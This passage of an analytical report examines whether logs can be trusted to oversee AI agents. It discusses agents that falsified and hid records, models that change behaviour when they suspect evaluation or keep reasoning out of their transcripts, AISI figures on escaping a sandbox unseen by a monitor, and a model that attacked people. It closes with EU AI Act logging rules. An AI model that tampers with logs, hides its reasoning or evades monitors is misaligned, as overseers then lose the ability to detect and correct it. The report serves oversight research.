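METR doubted that agents had gone from small test markers to complete concealment without leaving some cases of middling severity, and it found none.

The argument assumes that agents improve their methods gradually, and METR's evidence partly supports this. The agents developed increasingly sophisticated techniques over several days, and METR had a long record of their failures to erase earlier entries.

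But the group's gradual progress doesn't mean that each agent progressed gradually, because most of the agents that falsified a call had copied a ready-made method. If one agent had produced a reliable way to hide everything, the rest could have adopted it without any halfway attempts. Only the developers' drafts would then have been intermediate cases, and METR could have missed a few drafts much more easily than a hundred.

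The argument also depends on METR being able to see such cases, which is less certain because its classifier has known misses and container resets leave gaps.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an investigator begins with a 5 per cent suspicion that some agent tampered extensively and hid it. If METR's search would have found at least one intermediate case 70 per cent of the time after such tampering, finding none lowers the suspicion to about 1.6 per cent. If agents could skip most of the intermediate steps and the search would have found one only 20 per cent of the time, the suspicion barely moves, to 4 per cent. (Both figures assume that intermediate cases never occur without extensive tampering.)

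For the transcripts METR had, up to 13 July, the higher detection rate seems closer to the truth, because the agents talked openly about their methods and had no known reason to hide them from one another. The argument is much weaker after that date, because the administrator rights that agents gained would have let them edit messages on the board fairly easily, without preparatory steps.

The argument will probably also weaken as models improve. In the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence. That is the best reading of the known incidents, though well-concealed incidents are less likely to be discovered. Rein recommends treating an agent's transcript and reasoning as untrusted input, and the software that records them as critical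 to security.

### Clean logs from tests

Developers and evaluators often use clean logs from tests to predict how an agent will behave in deployment. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives many of the figures. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning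 that the evaluators were reading it.

Suppose that an agent falsifies a record in 2 per cent of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 1,000 test runs, only the other 40 runs could contain a false record. The chance that all 40 are clean, and so that the evaluator sees 1,000 clean logs, is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. If the evaluator finds no false records, the upper bound on the falsification rate when the agent doesn't suspect a test is 7.5 per cent (3/40), not 0.3 per cent (3/1,000).

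This is close to the worst case. However, a model that wonders whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and the 96 per cent comes from a single set of tests. A model may also behave well in both settings. In practice, these explanations are hard to tell apart. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested after the July incident, but disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being evaluated.

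A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down, so an evaluator can't rule out such suspicion by keeping only the runs in which the model never mentions a test. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models it had tested before. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Awareness can also change what an agent writes in the log without changing what it does. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

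AISI also measured how often models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, and earlier models did so in less than 15 per cent. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it refused the task in 64 per cent of episodes, so about 16 per cent of all episodes ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so the absence of an alert is better evidence against a complicated escape than against a simple one.

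Misconduct in a test should count for more than good conduct, since a model may behave well only because it believes someone is watching. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July test in simulation for AISI and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds for believing this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

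### What the law requires operators to record

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most direct logging rules for AI systems in European law. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 26(6) requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents.

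None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the obligations were due to start. According to National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also says the Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. Until the duties apply to a system, an investigator can't count on the Act to ensure that six months of its logs exist.

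Many sandboxes will remain outside these rules even after 2028. A general coding agent is not automatically a high-risk system, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption would probably have covered OpenAI's July evaluation.

The articles on logging, as adopted, do not expressly require operators to protect logs from the system that the logs describe. Article 12 covers what people must be able to see from the logs, but not where to store them or who may change them. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but an agent that edits its own log is not obviously a third party. A regulator could perhaps derive a duty to protect logs from the general cybersecurity requirement, or technical standards could add one. On the wording alone, an operator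 might well comply even if the agent's own tools can overwrite the log file.

Sardianos and colleagues also point out that these duties assume one operator controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations work together, no party has the whole record. Sardianos and colleagues also consider six months a short time to keep logs, given how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. An operator that discovers an intrusion in the seventh month could already have lawfully deleted the relevant logs.
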